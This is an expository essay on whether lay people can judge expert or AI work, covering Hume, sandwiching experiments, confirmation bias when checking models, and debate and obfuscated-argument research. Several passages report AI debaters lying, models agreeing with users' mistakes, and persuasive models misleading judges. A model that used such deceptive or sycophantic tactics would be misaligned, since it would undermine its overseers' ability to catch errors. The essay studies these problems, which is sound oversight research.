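David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the classic defence of trained judges. Hume accepted that beauty depends on the perceiver's feelings, but denied that everyone's taste is equally good. He argued that the standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense and fine perception, have experience judging and comparing many works, and are free of prejudice.

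David Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Trained readers noticed something in the prompted models' prose that lay readers missed or didn't mind, and Pangram's scores later confirmed that it was there. The scores don't prove that it made the prose worse, or that lay readers who enjoyed the prose were mistaken about enjoying it.

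Hume could also point to the trained readers' agreement, since a joint verdict requires agreement and the lay readers barely agreed with one another. But the 28 writers came from a few American programmes, so their verdicts may not be independent. Trained taste also changes. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain, and few critics today would agree with him.

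An older tradition favours the judgment of the people a work is made for. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a guest judges a feast better than the cook does. If someone writes a thriller or a birthday verse to please general readers, the test is whether it pleases them, and a trained reader who dislikes it may be a poor guide. Chakrabarty and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they discuss copyright. American courts ask whether copying harms the market for a work, and the researchers treat their lay readers as broadly representative of book buyers.

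Some commentators on the poetry experiment sided at least partly with the lay readers. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor suggests that the result may simply be a matter of taste. A 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which used the paper's title, argued that people's poor taste does little to make the finding less important. Davis thought it almost objectively true that a real Whitman poem was better than ChatGPT's imitation, but he allowed that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable. He also suspected that poets who wrote for a wide public, such as Longfellow or Kipling, would have done better with these readers than Eliot or Plath.

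*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) offers some evidence that readers want different things. The study combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 judges, and identified which of 17 text features, such as coherence and sentence length, best predicted each judge's preferences. The judges fell into two groups. One, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, cared more about how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was, and how the emotional tone changed. Training didn't fully determine which group a reader belonged to. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a proposal for judging very short stories, recommends using both kinds of reader, with experts judging technique and originality and general readers judging accessibility and engagement.

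Hume accepted that some differences in taste are not errors. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any of these ages. Similarly, a reader who understands a difficult poem and still prefers an easy one does not seem to be making an error.

A preference can still depend on a mistake about the text. If Porter and Machery are right, some of their participants marked a poem down because they wrongly thought it made no sense. As with the answers about blood clots, explaining the difficult lines and asking again would separate these readers from those who simply liked the other poem more. Porter and Machery asked for only one rating, so we can't tell from their results how many participants were of each kind.

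## Laypeople who question the model they are checking

A rater can ask a language model to define its terms, give its reasons or answer again, much as a lawyer cross-examines an expert witness. A model is easier to cross-examine in one respect, because the rater can clear the conversation and repeat a question without the model having any record of its first answer. But everything the rater learns this way comes from the model being checked. If the model is wrong about an answer, it may also be wrong about the definitions and reasons behind it.

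### The first sandwiching experiment

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chat assistant that often got them wrong. Participants could talk to it however they liked. One group answered exam-style questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions about long stories from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit. QuALITY had already shown that people who could see a story for only 45 seconds could not answer reliably, so a quick keyword search isn't enough.

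Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. They saw the correct answer after each question, which let them learn what kinds of questioning worked. Somebody supervising a model on a problem with no known answer would not get this feedback. The feedback probably made little difference, though, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

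| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists or unhurried readers (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best method, the model wrote 20 lines of reasoning for each question, and a second model, trained to predict which text raters would favour, chose which one to base the answer on. People working with the model still did about ten percentage points better than this method. The vote gave more weight to participants who were more confident.

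These figures come from four people per set, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group. Without the model, one of the excluded people had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's scores. They were excluded because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but this also made it harder to see whether the model's help is useless or harmful to some people.

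Working with the model also made participants more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, going from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time.

### What the participants asked

One MMLU question was about a deed for farmland that allowed later division only into plots of at least two acres and allowed only single-family houses. Participants had to say whether this was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant. One participant asked the model what each term meant. It answered that an affirmative covenant is a promise to do something, a negative covenant is a promise not to do something, and an easement lets one person use another's land. With these definitions, a person without legal training can see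 that the restriction is a negative covenant. This is close to a direct check because the participant can follow the reasoning, but the definitions still come from the model.

With QuALITY, participants also asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. Even when the model paraphrased, it often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led them to the right passage.

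Another technique was to give the model each option as a separate true-or-false statement, resetting the conversation in between. It failed one participant on a question about which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The correct answer was authoritarian. In one conversation, the model ranked democratic leadership first and laissez-faire last. In the next, it ranked "participative" leadership above democratic and called authoritarian the least effective. The participant chose democratic. The contradiction was a reason to distrust the model, but comparing the two replies could not reveal the correct answer because both rejected it.

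Participants came to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also found that it readily accepted corrections, which helped when they were right, but it sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings. Someone who suggests a mistaken idea and sees the model agree may take this as independent support.

### Two hundred people and a model that is usually right

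A rater can benefit from a model without questioning it, because someone who accepts every answer will be right exactly as often as the model. Questioning improves accuracy only if it makes the rater right more often than the model, as Bowman's participants were. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether other people could also do better than the model in fields they knew little about.

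In Study 1, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban. Lojban is an invented language based on formal logic, and few people have studied it. In each Lojban question, the participant had to tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled version of it.

Recchia and colleagues had asked GPT-3.5 every question beforehand, and gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had not. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. They first estimated the probability of each option unaided, then questioned the model, and then revised their estimates. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question and could not use the web. A tutorial taught them the techniques Bowman's participants had recommended, including resets.

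Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation with the model to 71% after it. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that participants would be more accurate than the model, but participants would have scored 75% by always deferring to it.

The conversations helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but on average they also moved people towards the model's answer when it was wrong. After the average shift, someone who started undecided, at 50%, would have given the model's answer a probability of 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

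### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of questions. A rater ends up with the right answer on a share *r* of those questions, and on a share *w* of the questions that the model gets wrong. The rater's overall accuracy is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

A rater who always defers has *r* = 1 and *w* = 0, so they score *p*. To do better, a rater has to correct more errors than they introduce.

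Participants in Study 1 gave 768 answers, 576 to questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and 192 to questions that it had answered wrongly. They were right on 72 of the 192, so *w* was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right on about 473 of the 576, so *r* was about 82%. Compared with the model, they gained 72 right answers but lost about 103, and this net loss of about 31 put their accuracy four percentage points below the model's.

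When the model was wrong, talking to it left participants less accurate, at 37.5%, than guessing would have. Each question had two options, so participants who tossed a coin would have got about 96 of the 192 right.

With the same *r* and *w*, participants would have seemed successful if the model had been weaker. If it had been right on half the questions, they would have scored 60%, ten points more than if they had always deferred. If it had been right on 96%, as the leading models are on GPQA Diamond, they would have scored 80%, 16 points less than if they had always deferred. The two strategies break even at a model accuracy of about 68%. Real people would probably defer more to a better model, but the calculation shows that the same skill at checking can look useful or harmful depending only on the model's accuracy.

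A single accuracy figure can also hide a rater's skill. If a model is right 75% of the time, a rater who always defers to it scores 75%, and so does a rater who keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 60% of its errors. Only the second rater can warn anyone about a mistake. Someone who wants to know whether people can supervise a model therefore needs both *r* and *w*.

In the second part of Study 1, half the participants read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each option, much like a single round of debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and the planned analysis found no significant advantage. But when the model had been wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this second analysis, so the result needs replication.

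Reading both arguments also made people more cautious about the model. For someone who started with no preference, the average shift would have raised the probability they gave the model's answer to 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments. Participants who had read the arguments did worse overall on the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The model was right three times out of four, so those who hadn't read them scored better by putting more confidence in it.

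### How some participants caught errors

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had answered the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer and did not overtly contradict itself later. Models can give different answers to the same question, so these participants may not have had to catch an error. Four others seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six learned nothing useful, one looked at an outside source and one already knew the answer.

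In the remaining 40 conversations, about one in five of the 192 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning, or did both. When a question has two options, finding a contradiction can be enough to move someone to the other option. The question about Lewin's experiment had four, so after rejecting the model's answer the participant would still have had three to choose from.

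This method depends on the model being inconsistent. It would fail with a model that consistently makes the same mistake, like the one in Bowman's earlier example that repeats a popular medical error, and with one that deceives competently. As models become more consistent, a rater who relies on contradictions will find fewer of them and will miss the errors that remain.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from the participants' questioning. They gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. No participant's strategy raised its accuracy by the target of ten percentage points. The best strategy, from someone who held unusually long conversations, raised it to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the long exchanges mainly gave the model more room to reconsider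 its answer, as asking it to reason step by step does.

### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

In Study 2, participants had more time, better pay and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had passed a short trial, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. The questions were on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. GPT-4 had written a reasoned answer to each, and 36 of the 48 answers were right.

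1. The participant read the question and used a slider to set the probability of each of the two options.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and set the slider again. Half the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching.
3. The participant searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and set the slider a final time.

One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, so anyone could check the answer directly by looking up both words. A participant's screen recording shows a search for both and a visit to an online Lojban dictionary, which defines *krixa* as to cry out, yell or howl.

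Such checks did not raise accuracy above the model's. Participants who saw the suggested questions scored 73% and the others scored 74%, but they would have scored 75% by always deferring to the model. Ten other people, who searched without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but scores varied far less among those who had seen the model's answers, as we would expect if many of them had deferred.

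Reading the model's answer made participants more confident in it, and the web search then increased their confidence further. This happened even when the answer was wrong. It also happened in a second wave of 39 participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Automation bias could lead someone to skip the search, whereas a person with confirmation bias may search diligently and still count every supported detail in the model's answer as support for its conclusion.

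A participant can reasonably become more confident in an answer that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a participant gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose 40% of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 83%. But across all the wrong answers, the participant's average confidence should fall from 75% to 50%, because it drops to zero for the 40% that the search exposes and rises to 83% for the rest. In the study, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. Participants therefore probably gave too much weight to what they found, although there were only 12 wrong answers, and web pages on those topics may have been unusually misleading.

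*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes some participants' explanations of such cases. One had researched hearsay, or second-hand statements, which courts usually exclude as evidence unless an exception applies. They decided that several exceptions applied and saw no reasoning in favour of the other option. A layperson can find a list of the exceptions in minutes, but judging whether a court would apply them to the facts takes training. Another participant found nothing that specifically disputed the model's answer and considered giving it a probability of 100%. A third couldn't follow the law and simply deferred to the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". Deferring was a reasonable policy on these questions.

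The suggested research questions did not solve the problem. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought that 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was only 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who saw the suggestions did slightly worse than people who didn't (72% against 74%). The second wave showed no significant difference. Someone who follows a suggestion that leads nowhere has less time to look for the model's error, and may become more confident because the details they checked were correct.

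### What Bowman's participants already knew

A difference in prior knowledge may explain much of why Recchia's participants failed where Bowman's had succeeded. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of Bowman's experiment to see what successful participants had done. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

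This suggests that people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. The message counts alone don't prove it, because people ask more about difficult questions and are more likely to get those wrong whatever their approach.

A rough calculation shows how much the strategy could achieve. Participants scored 57.2% on MMLU without help. After the same correction for guessing as for GPQA, with four options per question, that means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had answered those questions themselves and accepted the model's answers to the other 57%, and the model had been right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4%. The assumptions are generous, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know. Still, combining the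 participants' knowledge with the model's answers could account for most of the gain, without anyone detecting an error in an unfamiliar field.

The benefit of this strategy shrinks as models improve. On the same assumptions, adding what these participants knew to a model that was right 96% of the time would raise its accuracy by less than two points. Recchia's participants had less knowledge to add. Their unaided score of 55% on questions with two options corresponds to knowing about one answer in ten. They could still have scored about 78% by answering those questions themselves and deferring to the model on the rest. They scored 71% because they also rejected many right answers to questions they knew little about.

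QuALITY showed no such pattern, as participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong. They could not know the answers in advance, because the questions were about a story they had no time to finish. The gain there more likely came from dividing the work. The model found passages, and participants, who could understand the passages, judged whether these answered the question.

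### Guiding a model through small choices

In all these experiments, people questioned a model about an answer that was already fixed. *Interactive oversight* instead has the person make decisions before the model produces its work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies this to website design, where a user may start with a request as vague as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".

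An AI agent divides the request into a tree of smaller decisions under five headings, such as core functions and business rules. At each branch, the user picks from a few options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The agent then summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. At the end, a model writes a requirements document describing for programmers what the website should do.

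The experiment used 37 documents that language models had reconstructed from real websites, and treated each one as what the user wanted. The score was the share of the original document's requirements that the new document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the method scored 67%, compared with 50% for an ordinary conversation and 48% for a programming tool that wrote the document without asking the user anything. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method scored 55% and conversation scored 36%, which is the 54% improvement reported in the paper. But Gemini's own programming tool scored 46% without any conversation, so the gain over the better alternative was about 19%.

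A language model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert user in these tests. Another model, Qwen3-235B, took the place of the expert and judged most of the results. The simulated user had the full original document, so it could look up the answer to a question about refund rules, for example. A person with a vague idea for a website may never have thought about refunds, and might just choose the first option that sounded sensible.

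The paper also reports a trial in which one hired non-expert worked on ten cases from given requirements. The documents came closer to the requirements as the person answered more questions. This suggests that a human can operate the system, but a trial with one person can't show how well people in general would do, especially with wishes of their own.

Users of the method also make a different kind of judgement from Recchia's participants. They are the best authority on whether their recipe site should allow comments, and a list of options can remind them of things they forgot to mention, but they are not an authority on whether the site stores passwords securely. For such questions, they can answer "don't know" and leave the decision to the model.

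## Laypeople who judge a debate between experts

A person who questions one model depends on it for definitions, reasons and quotations. Debate adds a second model whose task is to expose the first one's mistakes, in the hope that a judge will recognise flaws they could not have found alone. For example, a lay rater could easily miss the mistake in the forum member's claim that blood thinners dissolve clots, but would know what to look up if an opponent disputed it.

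*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a version of debate in which two models argue for different answers, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers could train models to win this game much as they train them to win at Go. Irving and Askell hypothesize that the best strategy would be to give true and useful answers, because the opponent could expose a false one.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person choosing a holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska model objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the Bali model answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the Alaska model has no reply. The person has heard nothing about the heat or the length of the flight. But if the Alaska model is good at predicting which objections will succeed, its choice of the passport objection is evidence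 that other objections to Bali would also have failed.

Debate can work only if the judge can check some of the facts, either by recognising them as true once somebody presents them or by looking them up. For example, if two debaters saw how a coin landed and the judge didn't, their arguments can't help the judge work out which side it landed on.

A lay judge can sometimes settle a debate by checking one small fact, if the debaters narrow their disagreement down to it. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. The debaters can mark areas of the picture, and at the end each may reveal one pixel, which is the only evidence the judge can be sure is true. In their example, the liar claims that an ear sticks out from behind some bricks. The honest player marks an area that would have to contain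 both brick and ear if this were true, and says it is all one colour, and the liar resigns. Honest players won most of the informal games, but people may be worse at inventing details than models would be.

Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who accepts good corrections would reach better answers, while a strongly biased one might reward a liar who played to the bias. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some level of ability, and Irving and Askell didn't know whether ordinary people were above it.

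### Two debates about computer science

Irving and Askell also describe a few informal debates in which the judge lacked training. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal.

A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve within certain limits. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. BPP has the same limit on steps, but the computer may make random choices and needs to be right only two-thirds of the time on any input. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes errors rare, and with 101 repetitions the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

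The question is therefore whether coin tosses ever let a computer quickly solve a problem that it could not solve quickly without them. Testing whether a large number is prime once looked like a possible example, because the only methods proved to be both fast and reliable were randomised. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a fast method that uses no randomness. Researchers generally expect P and BPP to be equal, but nobody has proved it.

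Both debaters knew theoretical computer science, and one of them lied. They could show a small piece of a definition from Wikipedia, but no page that answered the question. One layperson was present but said little, and several others read the finished transcript, so that they couldn't detect the lie from a debater's face or voice. Even the layperson who had been present chose the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake, although that would have been easy.

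Irving and Askell don't say what the misunderstanding was, but several are possible. A judge might think the question asks whether anyone has proved the classes equal. Or the judge might read that BPP allows coin tosses and P does not, and conclude that the classes must differ, even though two different sets of rules can allow a computer to solve exactly the same problems. The honest debater could have cleared up either mistake in a sentence.

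In a later debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The debaters, Blue and Red, disagreed about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's *N* inputs makes its output true. Blue said the number of steps probably grows exponentially with *N*, and Red said it grows only as *N*². With 100 inputs, *N*² is 10,000 steps, whereas Grover's algorithm, the quantum method Blue cited, takes about 2⁵⁰, or more than a million billion. Red was lying, and attributed the fast solution to Shor's algorithm, which actually factors whole numbers.

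Each debater could quote one true sentence from Wikipedia, but anything else they said could be false. Blue quoted the quantum mechanics rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to 1. Squaring the size of a state's amplitude gives that state's probability. At each step, Red's method moved a small amount from one amplitude to another. If the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.6, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first amplitude to the second makes both 0.7, and the probabilities then add up to only 0.98. A judge who accepts the rule can check this arithmetic with a calculator.

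Red answered that a measurement after each step restored the total. Blue replied that the rule also had to hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its word limit. All the judges correctly chose Blue, although the judge who took part in the debate had said there was "a lot going on here that's over my head".

Blue's final calculation also mistakenly adds the small amount to both amplitudes, although Red's method subtracts it from one of them. Blue's conclusion is still right after the correction, but nobody in the transcript mentions the mistake. The judges may have chosen the honest debater without checking the algebra, perhaps because Red had been reluctant to write the method out. Irving and Askell offer the transcript as an illustration, not as data.

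### Debates about an unread story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate on a larger scale in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, with only one or two turns of debate, had not helped judges. The new study used difficult two-option questions from QuALITY. The debaters could read the story each question was about, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate.

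For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The same 19 people served as debaters, advisers and judges. Twelve of them belonged to New York University's debate team, so the judges were unusually practised at weighing arguments. In other sessions, GPT-4 generated the arguments.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar experiment in which models did all the arguing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story chose the most persuasive. The judges were 21 hired people, selected from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two options.

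| Who argued | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

The percentages show how often the judges chose the correct answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate with debates between people than with a single human adviser, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The test treated the sessions as independent, although the same people took part repeatedly. The sessions with a single adviser also began months after the debates.

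The judges' scores depended on their confidence as well as their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and subtracted 0.05 for each time the judge continued. A judge who stopped at once and called the options equally likely would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with a single human adviser. They were right 74% of the time with the adviser, yet would have scored better by calling the options equally likely. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 of the loss. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a judge who gives the wrong answer a probability of 95% scores −4.3.

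Human advisers who argued alone for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In half of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal the crucial passage, which an opponent could have quoted. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This may be why debate gave no advantage with GPT-4.

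Debate still depended on the honest side arguing well. In 46% of the judges' mistakes about debates between people, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement.

Letting judges ask questions made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates, but it seemed to help after the debate about P and BPP. This may be because judges can usually understand a debate about a character in a story without asking for definitions.

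Both experiments withheld a text from the judges, so they tested the effect of lacking information rather than training. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information. They also think the method needs quotations the judge can trust, because otherwise a debater could defend a wrong answer by inventing a different story.

In both experiments, one debater argued for the correct answer and another for the wrong one, and the single adviser was wrong half the time. A model in ordinary use may be right far more often, and always accepting its answer could then be more accurate than judging debates. Debate would then be useful mainly for finding the model's remaining errors and for training models not to make them.

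### Judges who could not program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a New York University group tried to create a real gap in training by using non-programmers as judges. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. They either read a debate between two models or questioned one model that argued for the wrong output half the time. They could also use a search engine.

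For example, suppose a Python program adds up numbers[1::2], where numbers is the list 4, 7, 1, 9. The expression means "start at position 1 and take every second number". Python counts positions from 0, so position 1 holds the 7, and the answer is 7 + 9 = 16. A non-programmer would probably start with the 4 and get 4 + 1 = 5. An honest debater could explain how Python counts, and the judge could look it up. The judge would see the whole program from the start, so nobody would need to supply hidden text.

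The group ran two pilots, in which five people each judged two debates and questioned a single adviser twice, for ten sessions of each kind per pilot. All five had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. The first pilot used fairly easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when the instructions suggested lying. The group removed those instructions and gave the model arguing the wrong side a false record of how the program had run, but that model still made obvious mistakes.

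The models could not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions, and they made too many mistakes on either side of harder ones. Honest and dishonest arguments also tended to differ visibly in style or layout, which could have shown judges which side was dishonest. Judges did so well with a single adviser that debate had little room to improve on it. The group therefore dropped the project in that form, but did not count it as evidence against debate.

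Judges visited fewer than one website per session on average. One reader suggested that the judges should have asked both models what to search for. That would have helped most in debates about points such as how Python counts, which a judge can settle by checking an ordinary reference page.

In the first study of *Confirmation bias*, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, people who had read arguments for both options did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. More recent debate experiments on questions that require skill have used models as judges, so they provide little direct evidence about people. Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges did at least as well when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments. When both debaters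 were wrong, the judge tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, a problem that could not arise in the QuALITY experiments because one side always had the right answer.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reported better results on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat a single adviser, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairings included Claude Opus 4.6 debating before the slightly weaker Opus 4.5. Irving and Askell had expected this kind of threshold, but a result for models can't show whether lay people would be above it.

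A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that oversight researchers have mostly measured verdicts and seldom checked whether judges found the real error. They assembled correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most of them with specialists' notes on the errors. One test uses arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about which part is at fault. A lay judge who accepted such an argument would be marked correct on most earlier tests, but might well reject a sound program when given a similar argument.

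### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can sometimes keep an honest one from finding the flaw in an argument and pointing it out. They had people play both debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever the liar found a way to win. For instance, a liar could use an ambiguous word and decide what it meant only after hearing the reply. To counter this, they added cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question the liar as he or she was at an earlier point in the debate. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

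Debates matter because a judge often can't read the whole case for an answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's computation may be short, while a version a person could judge would be too long for the model to write out. In a recursive debate, the debaters therefore explore only one line of the argument. One side divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other contests one of them. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

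Suppose a liar says that 8,051 is prime, so it has no factor from 2 to 89. The liar splits this into three claims: no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. An opponent who knows that 83 × 97 = 8,051 contests the third. After the liar splits that range a few more times, the judge only has to divide 8,051 by 83.

If a number is hundreds of digits long, the opponent may know that it has factors without knowing what they are. When an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can do the same for a very large number whose factors nobody could find in a lifetime.

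The opponent then knows that one of the liar's smaller claims is false, but not which one, and the liar doesn't need to know either. If the liar makes ten claims in each round and only one is false, an opponent who has to guess has a one in a thousand chance of following the error through three rounds.

Here the opponent could win with a short explanation of the remainder test. On other questions, the honest side may have no short argument. A judge who accepts every long argument in which the opponent finds no error will then accept some false ones. Rejecting all such arguments would prevent this, but a dishonest opponent could then defeat a sound one by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

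In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents it as an answer to the problem of obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it can't reliably pick an estimate that is wrong in the direction it names.

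The mathematical guarantee applies only if small changes in the estimated probability that each step is right don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments don't meet this condition. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 90%. A debater would need very precise estimates to tell whether such an argument is probably sound, and a lay judge would have little hope of checking them.

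### Debaters who are more persuasive than people

Models have become much better at arguing since GPT-4 failed to lie convincingly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more persuasive than skilled human debaters. A human specialist arguing against a lying model might therefore lose despite knowing the truth. Models' persuasiveness also makes it riskier to rely on a single model that may be wrong, because the judge hears no reply.

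Measuring how far a speaker moves people doesn't show whether the truth wins when two equally persuasive models debate. Khan and colleagues tested this with models as judges. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When the judges heard from a single adviser instead, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

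In those debates, the side with the right answer could quote supporting passages from a story, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. An honest debater has a smaller advantage when the judge can't understand the evidence. If two very persuasive models argued over a research-level proof, each might convince a lay judge while it was speaking, and the judge would still have to choose between them.

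## Training models on lay ratings

If a judge picks the wrong side of a debate and a developer trains a model on that judge's choices, that one mistake can affect many of the model's later answers.

Developers usually first train a reward model on preference data to predict which answers raters will favour, because training a language model takes far more judgements than people can supply. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

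### How a choice becomes a score

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry rule, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games. Each answer has a score, *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will choose A is 50%. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73%. Developers adjust the model until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The scores therefore reflect how often raters chose an answer, whether or not they chose correctly.

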